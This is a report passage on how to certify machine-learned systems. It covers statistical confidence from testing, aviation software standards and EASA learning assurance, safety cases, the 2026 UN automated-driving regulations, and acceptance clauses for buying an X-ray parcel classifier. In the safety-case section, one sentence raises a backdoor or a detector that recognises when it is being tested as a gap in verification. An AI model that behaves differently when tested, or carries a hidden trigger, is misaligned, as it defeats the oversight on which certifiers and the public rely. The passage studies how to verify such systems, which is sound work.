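A simplified example shows how process evidence and testing combine. Suppose a system either never fails or fails once in 10,000 uses, and the verifier doesn't know which. Let d be the verifier's initial doubt, meaning the probability she gives to the worse possibility. After n uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the remaining doubt as

d(1 − p)ⁿ / [(1 − d) + d(1 − p)ⁿ]

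where p is 1/10,000. A system with that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 uses without failing. A verifier who began 90 per cent confident therefore has

0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent doubt left. One who began at 50 per cent has much more:

| Uses without a failure | Doubt left after starting 90% confident | Doubt left after starting 50% confident |
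|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 5% |

The less confident verifier needs about 32,000 failure-free uses to reach the same 4 per cent. If good process evidence had raised her confidence from 50 to 90 per cent before the test, she would have needed about 22,000 fewer uses. A single failure would show both verifiers that the system can fail, however confident they had been.

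If the worse possibility is instead one failure in 10 million uses, the same increase in confidence is equivalent to about 22 million uses without a failure. After 10,000 uses without a failure, the verifiers' doubts are still almost exactly 10 and 50 per cent, because even the worse system would almost certainly have passed. Process evidence is therefore most valuable where testing is least able to correct a mistaken judgement of that evidence.

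### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 90 per cent figure is the weak point of this calculation. A verifier may be able to explain why she trusts a developer, but she will struggle to justify a precise number. She would also need a probability for every other possible failure rate. Statisticians call this set of starting probabilities a prior.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the verifier needs to make only the few statements she can defend, and the method then finds the worst prior that agrees with them. Bishop and colleagues showed how to do this with a single statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000."

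The worst case assumes nothing beyond the statement. It assigns the full 90 per cent probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, although the true rate might be lower, and the other 10 per cent to whichever failure rate would do the most damage. Before any testing, that rate is 100 per cent, so the verifier has to allow for a failure probability of about 1 in 10 on the next use.

Testing changes the answer quickly. A system that always fails would not survive one trial, while one that fails once in a million uses would survive 10,000 trials but adds little risk. After 10,000 failure-free trials, the most damaging possibility is a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. In general, for a verifier who is 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most y, the probability of failure on the next use after n failure-free trials is at most about

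y + 0.04/n

If a verifier is 90 per cent confident, from evidence about how a system was developed, that its probability of failure per trial is at most y, then after n trials without a failure the worst-case probability of failure on the next trial is about y + 0.04/n. With y at 1 in 100,000, a hundred such trials reduce the worst case from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 2,500, and 10,000 trials reduce it to about 1 in 72,000. If the verifier is only 50 per cent confident, the 0.04 becomes 0.28.

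More trials shrink the second term but not the first. This verifier therefore cannot claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, however long she tests, unless she finds grounds for a stronger statement.

This limit matters more for learned systems than for conventional ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice aims to avoid or remove bugs, so it is evidence that a program has no faults, but weak evidence of whether a faulty one fails once in a thousand or once in a million uses. For a short conventional program, a verifier might defend 90 per cent confidence that it never fails. Then y is zero, and 10,000 trials bring the worst case down to about 1 in 250,000. Nobody expects a network that finds runways in photographs to be right every time, so its verifier needs a y above zero. To justify it, she needs evidence that links the developer's methods to a particular failure rate, and nobody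 has measured that link well.

The method explains why regulators ask for evidence that looks redundant. Strigini observes that a weaker backup claim would add nothing if the main claim were certain, but he thinks regulators are right to want evidence for one. The backup helps only early in a system's life, because a long record of safe operation eventually rules out the worst possibilities by itself.

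### What aviation asks of conventional software

The software standard for airliners is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Engineers assign software a level according to the harm its failure could cause, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
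|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and branch, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The objectives include writing plans, reviewing requirements, testing each requirement and tracing it to the code, and controlling changes. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do more of the checking. The standard does not equate a level with a failure rate, and engineers may not use the level to derive one for the aircraft's safety calculation. A certifier who accepts level A software relies on the second premise of the argument without quantifying it.

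Trained models fit this standard badly because engineers cannot trace a requirement to individual weights, and one test can exercise all of a network's code. The problem is smallest at level D, where developers need not review source code or measure how much of it the tests ran. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a developer could meet the level D objectives with their network for reading airport signs. They treated the training images as the network's requirements and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency, although training images cannot replace a specification.

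The same network can have different levels in different uses. The sign reader is level D when it reads signs aloud to a pilot, level C when it can brake an aircraft about to pass a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A when it guides an aircraft without a pilot. The level D argument does not apply to the other two uses.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which extends this discipline from the code to the learning process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added another V for the trained model, so the drawing became a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the stages, which for a runway detector would run roughly as follows:

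1. Engineers derive the detector's requirements and operational design domain from those of the aircraft.
2. The developer collects and labels images, checks that they cover the domain, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. The developer trains candidate networks and chooses one.
4. Testers measure the chosen network on independent images and estimate how much worse it could perform on new ones.
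5. Programmers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. Testers check the installed network, then the whole system, against the original requirements.

Converting the network can change its answers, for example when programmers round its weights to save memory. The sixth stage is therefore still necessary after a good score at the fourth.

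Learning assurance combines process evidence with results. The data records from the second stage show how the developer worked, while the measurements from the fourth and sixth show what the network does. Bounding how much worse the network could perform on new images is difficult, and EASA funded the MLEAP research project to look for practical methods.

EASA has also been cautious about where it accepts such evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service, learn from labelled examples and have no level A or B role. The runway detector, at level C, would just qualify. The argument for process evidence is strongest at levels A and B, where testing cannot demonstrate the required failure rates, but regulators do not yet trust learning assurance at those levels. For now it applies to less critical systems,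 for which testing can provide much more of the evidence needed.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, setting out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned to publish it in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

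The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on systems that operate with little or no human intervention and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. EASA opened the draft for ten weeks of consultation.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is writing a more detailed industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave June 2026 as the publication target (SAE and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE has since listed the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

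The FAA agrees with EASA that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems that learn, as the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning makes clear. It disagrees about the remedy. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on how developers work, and would rather evaluate the trained system that goes into the aircraft. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and to show that the system meets them:

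- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large its errors will be in use
- how much statistical confidence the developer has in the outputs
- how much the output changes when the input changes
- whether the developer's data cover all valid inputs

A tester can measure the first five largely from the finished system, but the last concerns the data used to develop it. Even an agency that prefers to judge systems by results therefore needs some evidence about how they were developed.

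Because of this disagreement, a manufacturer who wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work in the industry, warn that this could make learned systems too expensive to certify.

### Which records a test still needs

Durand and colleagues would certify the runway detector on its performance, without examining the network's internals. But they also require the applicant to follow software development processes suited to the system's level, so their proposal already includes process evidence.

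They divide the remaining records into those that certification requires and those that are good practice to keep. The required records are the certification set and whatever is needed to rebuild the detector, such as its architecture and weights. They think the images, random numbers and logs from training may matter less. They compare the network to a piece of hardware, which a certifier can test without knowing every step of its manufacture.

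Evidence about results is hard to separate from evidence about development methods. Durand and colleagues want applicants to confirm that nobody used the certification images to develop the detector. An inspector cannot check this from those images and the detector's weights alone. She also needs a record of the training images or of who had access to the certification set.

In their own procedure, a certification team or engineers acting for the FAA set aside some of the flight data each time the company collects it, before the developers see the rest. All the images from one landing stay in the same set, because a network trained on half of a landing would do well on the other half. The team then runs the detector on the reserved images and gives the developers only the results.

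Training records can also help show where a test result applies. Xwing deliberately trained its detector on the 65 airports where its aircraft fly, along with alternates for diversions. This is sensible, but a good score at those airports may not apply to a new one. If the airline adds a route to another airport, the certifier needs to know which airports were in the training data to decide whether the old result still holds.

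Some process evidence supports the test itself. The verifier cannot trust a detector's score without a log of who opened the certification set, even though the log does not make the detector any safer. Minutes of a design review document work that may well have made the detector safer, but nobody can say by how much. A verifier who doubts that good practice predicts low failure rates can therefore ignore the minutes and still insist on the log without contradiction.

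### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives the verifier a place to put each record. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A small part of a case for the runway detector might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 runway in 10,000 approaches | The four claims below and the test result |
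| The developers had not seen the test images | Access logs and the training-data record |
| The test conditions match those in service | Flight records |
| The testers recognised misses correctly | A second person's check of a sample of labels |
| The aircraft carries the version that passed | A hash of the installed weights |

Safety cases became common in British industries with serious hazards, such as nuclear power. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died, a public inquiry recommended them for offshore installations too. They are attractive for learned systems because they don't depend on a settled list of good practices. A developer can use new methods as long as it explains why they support its claims, and readers can see which claims lack evidence and ask about them.

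The best-known warning comes from a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up over several years. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on the case would have revealed the danger from fuel near a hot air duct. Instead, the case left about 40 per cent of hazards open and rated the relevant fire risk as improbable.

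Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because engineers had modified the aircraft in that time, including for refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by the operators themselves, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases".

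Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount other evidence. She recommended asking engineers to find out how the system could cause harm, and noted that little research showed that safety cases improve safety.

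Supporters have tried to build this scepticism into the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on safety arguments, want developers to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they answered each one. The search is useful if the people doing it want to find defeaters. A supplier with a launch date to meet usually does not, so a verifier has good reason to give the job to someone else.

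The criticism is fairly strong for learned systems. None of the claims in the table above covers a backdoor, a wet lens or a runway detector that detects when it is being tested. The table still looks complete because a reader can see when a listed claim lacks evidence, but not when a claim is missing.

### What regulators found when they prescribed results

Other industries have tried both approaches, and some researchers have compared them. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, distinguishes rules that prescribe a technology or a result from rules that require firms to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it. Under planning rules of this kind, food producers may have to identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur.

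Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator should prescribe technology when firms are alike, and results when it can measure them easily. Planning rules make most sense when firms differ and their results are hard to measure. Learned systems with rare, serious failures meet both conditions, which helps explain why EASA asks for learning assurance. A results-based rule is easier to apply to a chatbot that gives wrong answers in 5 per cent of cases, provided someone can recognise the wrong answers.

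The evidence that either approach works is thinner than its popularity suggests. Coglianese concluded in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in 2017, that the case for prescribing results was still largely theoretical. Planning rules have at least one large study in their favour. The economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Plants under these rules cut their releases more than the others did, according to her 2007 paper *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*

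Bennear could measure this because states had different rules while plants everywhere reported their own releases to the same national register. Some of the difference could therefore come from how plants reported their releases. Her result shows that rules about planning can improve outcomes, but nobody has comparable data on software developers to show whether DO-178C or learning assurance does.

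New Zealand's building code is an example of how rules about results can go wrong. The Building Act of 1991 introduced a code that stated what a building had to achieve and let builders choose how. Walls had to keep water out, and the structure generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would work as well.

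During the 1990s, many builders combined plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the frames. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost was NZ$11.3 billion.

The code had required the right result, but inspectors could not observe on the day of approval whether a frame would last 50 years. They had to predict it, often with little experience of the new combination of materials. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the affair in 2003, put most of the blame on weak accountability. Builders and certifiers had gained discretion, but the system did too little to make them answer for how they used it. Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004 that tightened controls on inspection and introduced a licensing scheme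 for builders.

Machine-learned systems share the features that caused the damage. To verify a failure limit of 1 in 10 million, as with a frame that must last 50 years, the verifier has to predict the result from other evidence. Each newly trained network is like a new combination of materials, and a certifier paid by the company it certifies has a reason to be lenient. Rules about results are safer when the verifier can observe failures soon and someone has to pay for those failures.

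A fleet of learned systems can report failures from its first day in service, whereas rot in a house can stay hidden behind plaster for years. A software supplier can also correct a fault in every copy at once. A regulator that kept the failure reports alongside the developers' process records could start to measure whether better methods lead to fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini regretted that the software industry had never measured this properly.

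## The 2026 United Nations rules for automated driving

The United Nations rules for automated driving set a required result and combine failure reports with evidence about how manufacturers work. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree vehicle rules, approved them on 24 June 2026 in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task while switched on. Manufacturers may build these systems from trained networks, handwritten code or both, because the drafters wanted the rules to be technology-neutral.

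The rules have two versions because countries check vehicles in different ways. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority typically approves a vehicle type before sale and other members recognise the approval. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts afterwards if it finds a defect. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

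Neither vote made the rules binding straight away. Governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the wait would be about a month. Countries that belong to the 1998 agreement should start putting some or all of the GTR into national law, or explain in writing why they can't, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

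### A careful driver as the legal standard

Under the rules, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), by Britain's Department for Transport, quotes the regulation as introducing the driver standard "as a general concept". British law already contains the same standard, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that will make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers.

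This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But nobody has settled what it means in practice. The department asked for evidence in 2025, and the replies produced no clear definition.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected it for three reasons. Collision records are unreliable in some areas, crash figures arrive only after the government has authorised a vehicle, and British trials are too small to give statistically significant results. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than the average driver. Showing that it was as safe as a careful driver would take even more miles.

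The department instead proposes ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. One is that developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which an average crash rate could hide. The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible for people but less certain for a neural network, which may drive faultlessly in a test and still fail to detect an unusual lorry.

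The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete comparison for automated lane keeping, in which a careful and competent driver is one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors could at least find such drivers and observe them.

The UN rules leave more of the choice to manufacturers. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it interpreted the driver standard, either by modelling a reference driver or by listing behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard while assuming quite different drivers. The forum plans to adopt the guidance in March 2027, possibly several weeks after the regulation takes effect.

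Critics who disagree about much else agree that the standard is hard to apply. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that nobody can yet quantify the comparison. The Alliance would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk. American law already uses that phrase to define vehicle safety, but unreasonable risk is no easier to measure than careful driving.

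Some of the required results are more specific. Under the draft GTR of January 2026, on which the Alliance was commenting, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable, because something may block a sensor and other people behave unpredictably. The word "cause" answers part of the objection, since a car hit from behind at a red light did not cause the crash, but it leaves unclear who is responsible when mud covers a camera. Because the rule permits no such collisions, testing can't prove that a system will always comply, though it can show that a system has broken the rule.

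The drafters also had to decide who counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the matter. The draft already described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

### How fixed tests work

UN Regulation No. 157, which the forum adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, shows what a firmer limit looks like. Suppose another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed. In the original text, the automated car had to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car entered the lane, was more than

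v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second every second. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. It must avoid a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but hitting one that cuts in 8 metres ahead does not break this rule. The rule applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

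American vehicle standards are similar in spirit, because the law requires them to be objective. In the test for electronic stability control, which stops a car from spinning, a machine steers the car through a swerve at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering ends, the car must be turning at no more than 35 per cent of its peak rate. But the standard is partly a detail specification, since it also requires equipment that can brake each wheel separately.

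Any competent tester would reach the same verdict on these tests, but each test covers only one situation. A short list of tests may be enough for a car that keeps its lane on a motorway, but not for one that drives through a city. Manufacturers can also prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did.

In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the new rules differ in relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the drafters did not prescribe a single performance metric.

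### What the new rules prescribe

The table sorts the main parts of the rules by whether they prescribe a result, a check or a way of working.

| Part | Kind of rule | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | Result | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver |
| Driving behaviour | Result | Cause no collisions; obey traffic rules |
| Safety management system | Way of working | Policies, responsibilities, training and control of suppliers, subject to audit |
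| Credibility of simulation | Way of working and check | The manufacturer justifies its test tools and the authority assesses them |
| Safety case | Check | The manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe, and the authority assesses the argument |
| Confirmatory tests | Check | The authority tries out scenarios of its own choosing |
| In-service monitoring | Check and way of working | The manufacturer collects safety data and reports serious events |
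| Data storage | Design | The vehicle carries equipment that records safety data |

The safety case is central because it connects a manufacturer's test results to the required level of safety. The draft GTR also calls for an independent review, but the Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Consumer Reports worries that, without independent assessment, American safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations".

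The Alliance opposes review before deployment in the United States, partly because it thinks no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR expects. If that is true, Consumer Reports has more reason to worry, because an authority without enough specialists would have to accept much of what the manufacturer told it, even where the law required a review.

The Alliance also argues that a safety management system does not guarantee any minimum level of safety. The evidence on development methods supports this, since nobody has measured how much good practice lowers failure rates. The Alliance wants objective driving tests instead, but acknowledges that researchers are still working out how to write them.

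It criticizes the simulation rules for extending to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulator. It would rather have authorities judge whether the simulator's outputs are reliable. Judging outputs is the better approach for common errors, because testers can also observe those on a track. For rare errors, they have to rely more on the competence of whoever built the simulator. Britain and the European Commission have already proposed using the simulation rules in Regulation No. 185 as a basis for virtual testing in other UN vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

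Confirmatory tests are less predictable for manufacturers than fixed tests. An assessor chooses the scenarios after reading the system description and the manufacturer's claims, according to a European Commission paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The scenarios may lie inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. If a manufacturer claims that its car recognises fog too thick to drive in and stops safely, the assessor can create that fog and check whether the car does so.

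Such tests can expose a false claim, but a car that passes 100 independent scenarios could still fail about 3 per cent of such scenarios in the long run. The assessor may also run the tests in simulation, but if the simulator is the manufacturer's own, the tests will share its errors. The draft GTR lets each country decide whether to hold confirmatory tests.

### Reports from the road

After approval, manufacturers must notify the authority quickly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports and send periodic reports on wider trends. This requires deciding which events are serious enough. The Alliance objects that a threshold based on "medical attention" might include an event after which a person buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A threshold based on towing might include a minor collision that stopped the car by damaging a sensor.

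Consumer Reports wants American manufacturers to report the distance driven as well, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million. It also wants them to report whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved.

Crashes are rare, so the European Commission is looking for earlier warning signs. In October 2026, it presented a study of SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of everyday driving in the United States that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash would be rated more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). Guessing would score 0.5.

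A regulator, however, needs to know whether fleets that often drive too close later have more crashes. The recordings also show human drivers, and an automated car may keep a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead but crash for a reason that this measure doesn't capture.

### Systems that change after approval

A system that adjusted its own weights on the road would soon differ from the one the authority had assessed. The drafters have left at least part of this problem to the second phase of their work, from 2026 to 2029. The work planned for that phase includes thresholds for system updates and "software parameter adaptation", which seems to cover such systems.

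A manufacturer can also collect recordings from its fleet, retrain the network and send every car the new version, without letting any car learn by itself. The authority then has to decide how large a change must be to need a new approval. The Alliance asks that manufacturers not have to recertify a system fully whenever they make small adjustments to its domain. This is reasonable if a manufacturer only adds a few similar streets, but riskier if it retrains the network for those streets, because the new version may behave differently on the old ones.

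### Putting the GTR into American law

Even if everyone agreed with the GTR, NHTSA could not copy it directly into its vehicle standards. The Alliance points out that those standards must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, while safety cases and management systems are largely about documents and organisation. It suggests putting these requirements in a separate kind of regulation, as NHTSA already does for crash reports. It also fears that people suing a manufacturer would obtain the company's internal safety analyses and use them against it. Despite these concerns, the Alliance supported adopting the GTR.

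Consumer Reports insists that a safety case must not exempt a manufacturer from existing vehicle standards. It is concerned that a broad judgement of "overall safety" would replace rules that the regulator can enforce.

For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a one-year comment period on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and management systems. China, by contrast, has based a national regulation on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

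### Requirements with no matching check

A results-based criterion needs a required outcome and a way to decide whether it has been met. On 30 September 2026, Britain submitted a paper showing that Regulation No. 185 does not always provide both. Some requirements in sections 6 and 7 have no specific assessment provision in section 8, and some assessment provisions in section 8 have no corresponding requirement.

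A requirement without its own provision may still be enforceable, since an assessor can ask about it when reviewing the safety case. But assessors in two countries might ask for different evidence, and under the 1958 agreement each country must recognise the other's approvals. Britain asked whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. Removing it would make the text consistent but leave authorities with less instruction on what to check.

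Governments will take this up in a new working group, ADS2, which scheduled its first session for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. The group's proposed mandate gives it until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, which must be performance-based and technology-neutral. It will decide by consensus, and none of the second-phase proposals is a rule yet.

Some governments want more detailed rules about how the car hands control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, propose requiring the car to give a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration throughout the handover. This would prescribe part of the design, but there is a good reason for it, as there was for naming the fuel an engine must run on. People will move between cars of different makes and need to recognise the warning in all of them.

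Another British paper, written with the country's Vehicle Certification Agency, considers whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model that uses the system. But the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and it could be unclear which of them is legally responsible.

### One network for the whole driving task

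In many automated cars, separate components detect objects, predict where they will go and plan the route. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. On 2 October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group consider what such systems mean for the rules. In its paper, Japan says that they respond flexibly to traffic and reduce the need for expensive detailed maps. It also raises concerns that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident.

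The required result applies unchanged to an end-to-end system, because whether a collision occurred doesn't depend on how the software works. The supporting evidence is harder to produce. When a system has separate components, a manufacturer can measure how often the detector misses a cyclist and include that figure in a fault tree. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or detected her but misjudged her speed. An end-to-end model may not produce the intermediate outputs needed for either analysis.

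The investigator can replay the recording and may see the model make the same mistake. This confirms that the model fails on that input, but doesn't show why it fails or which other inputs would cause the same failure. Yet the GTR expects manufacturers to determine the root causes of the events they report.

Judging these systems only by their crash counts, without examining causes, would work for common crashes once a large fleet is on the road. Before approval there is no such fleet, so the authority depends on the safety case, which is hardest to write for these systems.

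Japan suggests that governments identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then draft amendments. Such requirements would be hard to reconcile with the group's mandate to stay neutral between technologies.

In a presentation dated 22 October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisation instead, using an "AI management system" that covers data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. Governments would not need to write AI-specific product tests, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each updated model. This has practical appeal because developers can retrain a network many times in the years governments take to agree on a test.

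The Dutch proposal would also extend the part of the rules least connected to results. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure for changing a model, but the new model may still be worse than the old one. Authorities could still check results to some extent by requiring manufacturers to test each new version on scenarios that the authorities hold and regularly replace.

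## Buying a learned system: acceptance tests, updates and remedies

Britain found that some requirements in the United Nations rules had no matching check. A buyer can avoid that gap by writing each check into the contract beside its requirement. A performance specification already pairs results with checks, but a contract must also specify who holds the test data, who settles disputes over results and what happens if the product fails.

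Suppose a customs service wants software that examines X-ray images of parcels and flags any that contain a listed item, such as a lithium battery or a firearm part. Officers open the flagged parcels and let the rest through. Three clauses, given here with illustrative figures, could cover most of the agreement.

### Three clauses for one purchase

> **Clause 1. Result and test.** In images from the buyer's scanners, the tool must miss fewer than 1 per cent of parcels that contain a listed item and flag fewer than 5 per cent of other parcels. The buyer will test it on 628 parcels with a listed item and 2,000 without, none of which the supplier has seen. The buyer will accept the tool if it misses at most 2 parcels with a listed item and flags at most 83 without one.

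The clause needs both limits because a tool could meet the limit on misses by flagging every parcel. Each pass mark allows fewer errors than the stated percentage of the sample (1 per cent of 628 is about 6) because the buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that the tool meets each limit.

The test parcels are the certification set, and the buyer keeps them. Staff would do better to pack these parcels themselves than to use ones officers have seized, which show only what officers already catch. An annex to the contract would fix the mix of items, packaging and scanners. The supplier can have practice parcels packed to the same specification.

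> Clause 2: Disputed results. Either party may dispute a result within ten working days. Two examiners approved by both parties will check the parcel's contents without knowing what the tool reported. If both find that the buyer's record is wrong, the buyer will replace the parcel with the next one from a sealed reserve. Otherwise the result stands.

Mistakes in the buyer's records can easily outnumber the misses the contract allows. If 1 per cent of the parcels recorded as containing a listed item do not contain one, about 6 records in the set are wrong, and a perfect tool would fail the test because it correctly did not flag those parcels. The supplier will dispute only the results that count against it, so the buyer should also have the examiners check a random sample of the undisputed results.

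The examiners decide what was in the parcel, but they don't judge whether it was hard to see. If difficulty were a ground for removing a parcel from the test, the supplier could use it to exclude the failures the test is meant to count.

> Clause 3. Failure and change. If the tool fails, the supplier may correct it and resubmit it once, at its own expense, for a test on new parcels. If it fails again, the buyer may cancel and pay nothing. Acceptance covers only the version tested, at the sites named in this contract. If the tool misses 3 or more of the 100 test parcels the buyer sends through each month, the supplier must restore the last accepted version within 24 hours and receives no fee until the tool passes again.

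The clause allows only one resubmission because each attempt gives a bad tool another chance to pass by luck. The buyer doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless or explain why the tool failed.

Restoring the old version helps only if the new version caused the problem. If smugglers have changed how they pack batteries, the old version may do no better, and the service will need officers who can go back to examining the images themselves. A buyer that has dismissed those officers will find it hard to use its right to cancel.

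Standard terms can also weaken a remedy. Under the long-standing US federal terms for commercial products, the government can require a supplier to repair or replace a defective item after accepting it. The government must act before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. This is reasonable for a lorry, but a supplier may have updated a learned system several times before the buyer can prove a defect. The contract should state that an update does not end the buyer's rights.

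### How many trials, and who bears the risk

The test that needs the fewest parcels allows no misses. By the same calculation as for the runway detector, the buyer must test 299 parcels to show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1 per cent. The buyer's risk, the chance of accepting a tool that only just breaches the limit, is 5 per cent.

The supplier's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good tool. A tool that misses 1 parcel in 1,000 is ten times better than the contract requires, but it completes 299 parcels without a miss only 74 per cent of the time (0.999²⁹⁹), so the buyer rejects it about 26 per cent of the time.

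Allowing a few misses in a longer test reduces the supplier's risk and leaves the buyer's unchanged. The probability of exactly k misses in n parcels is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

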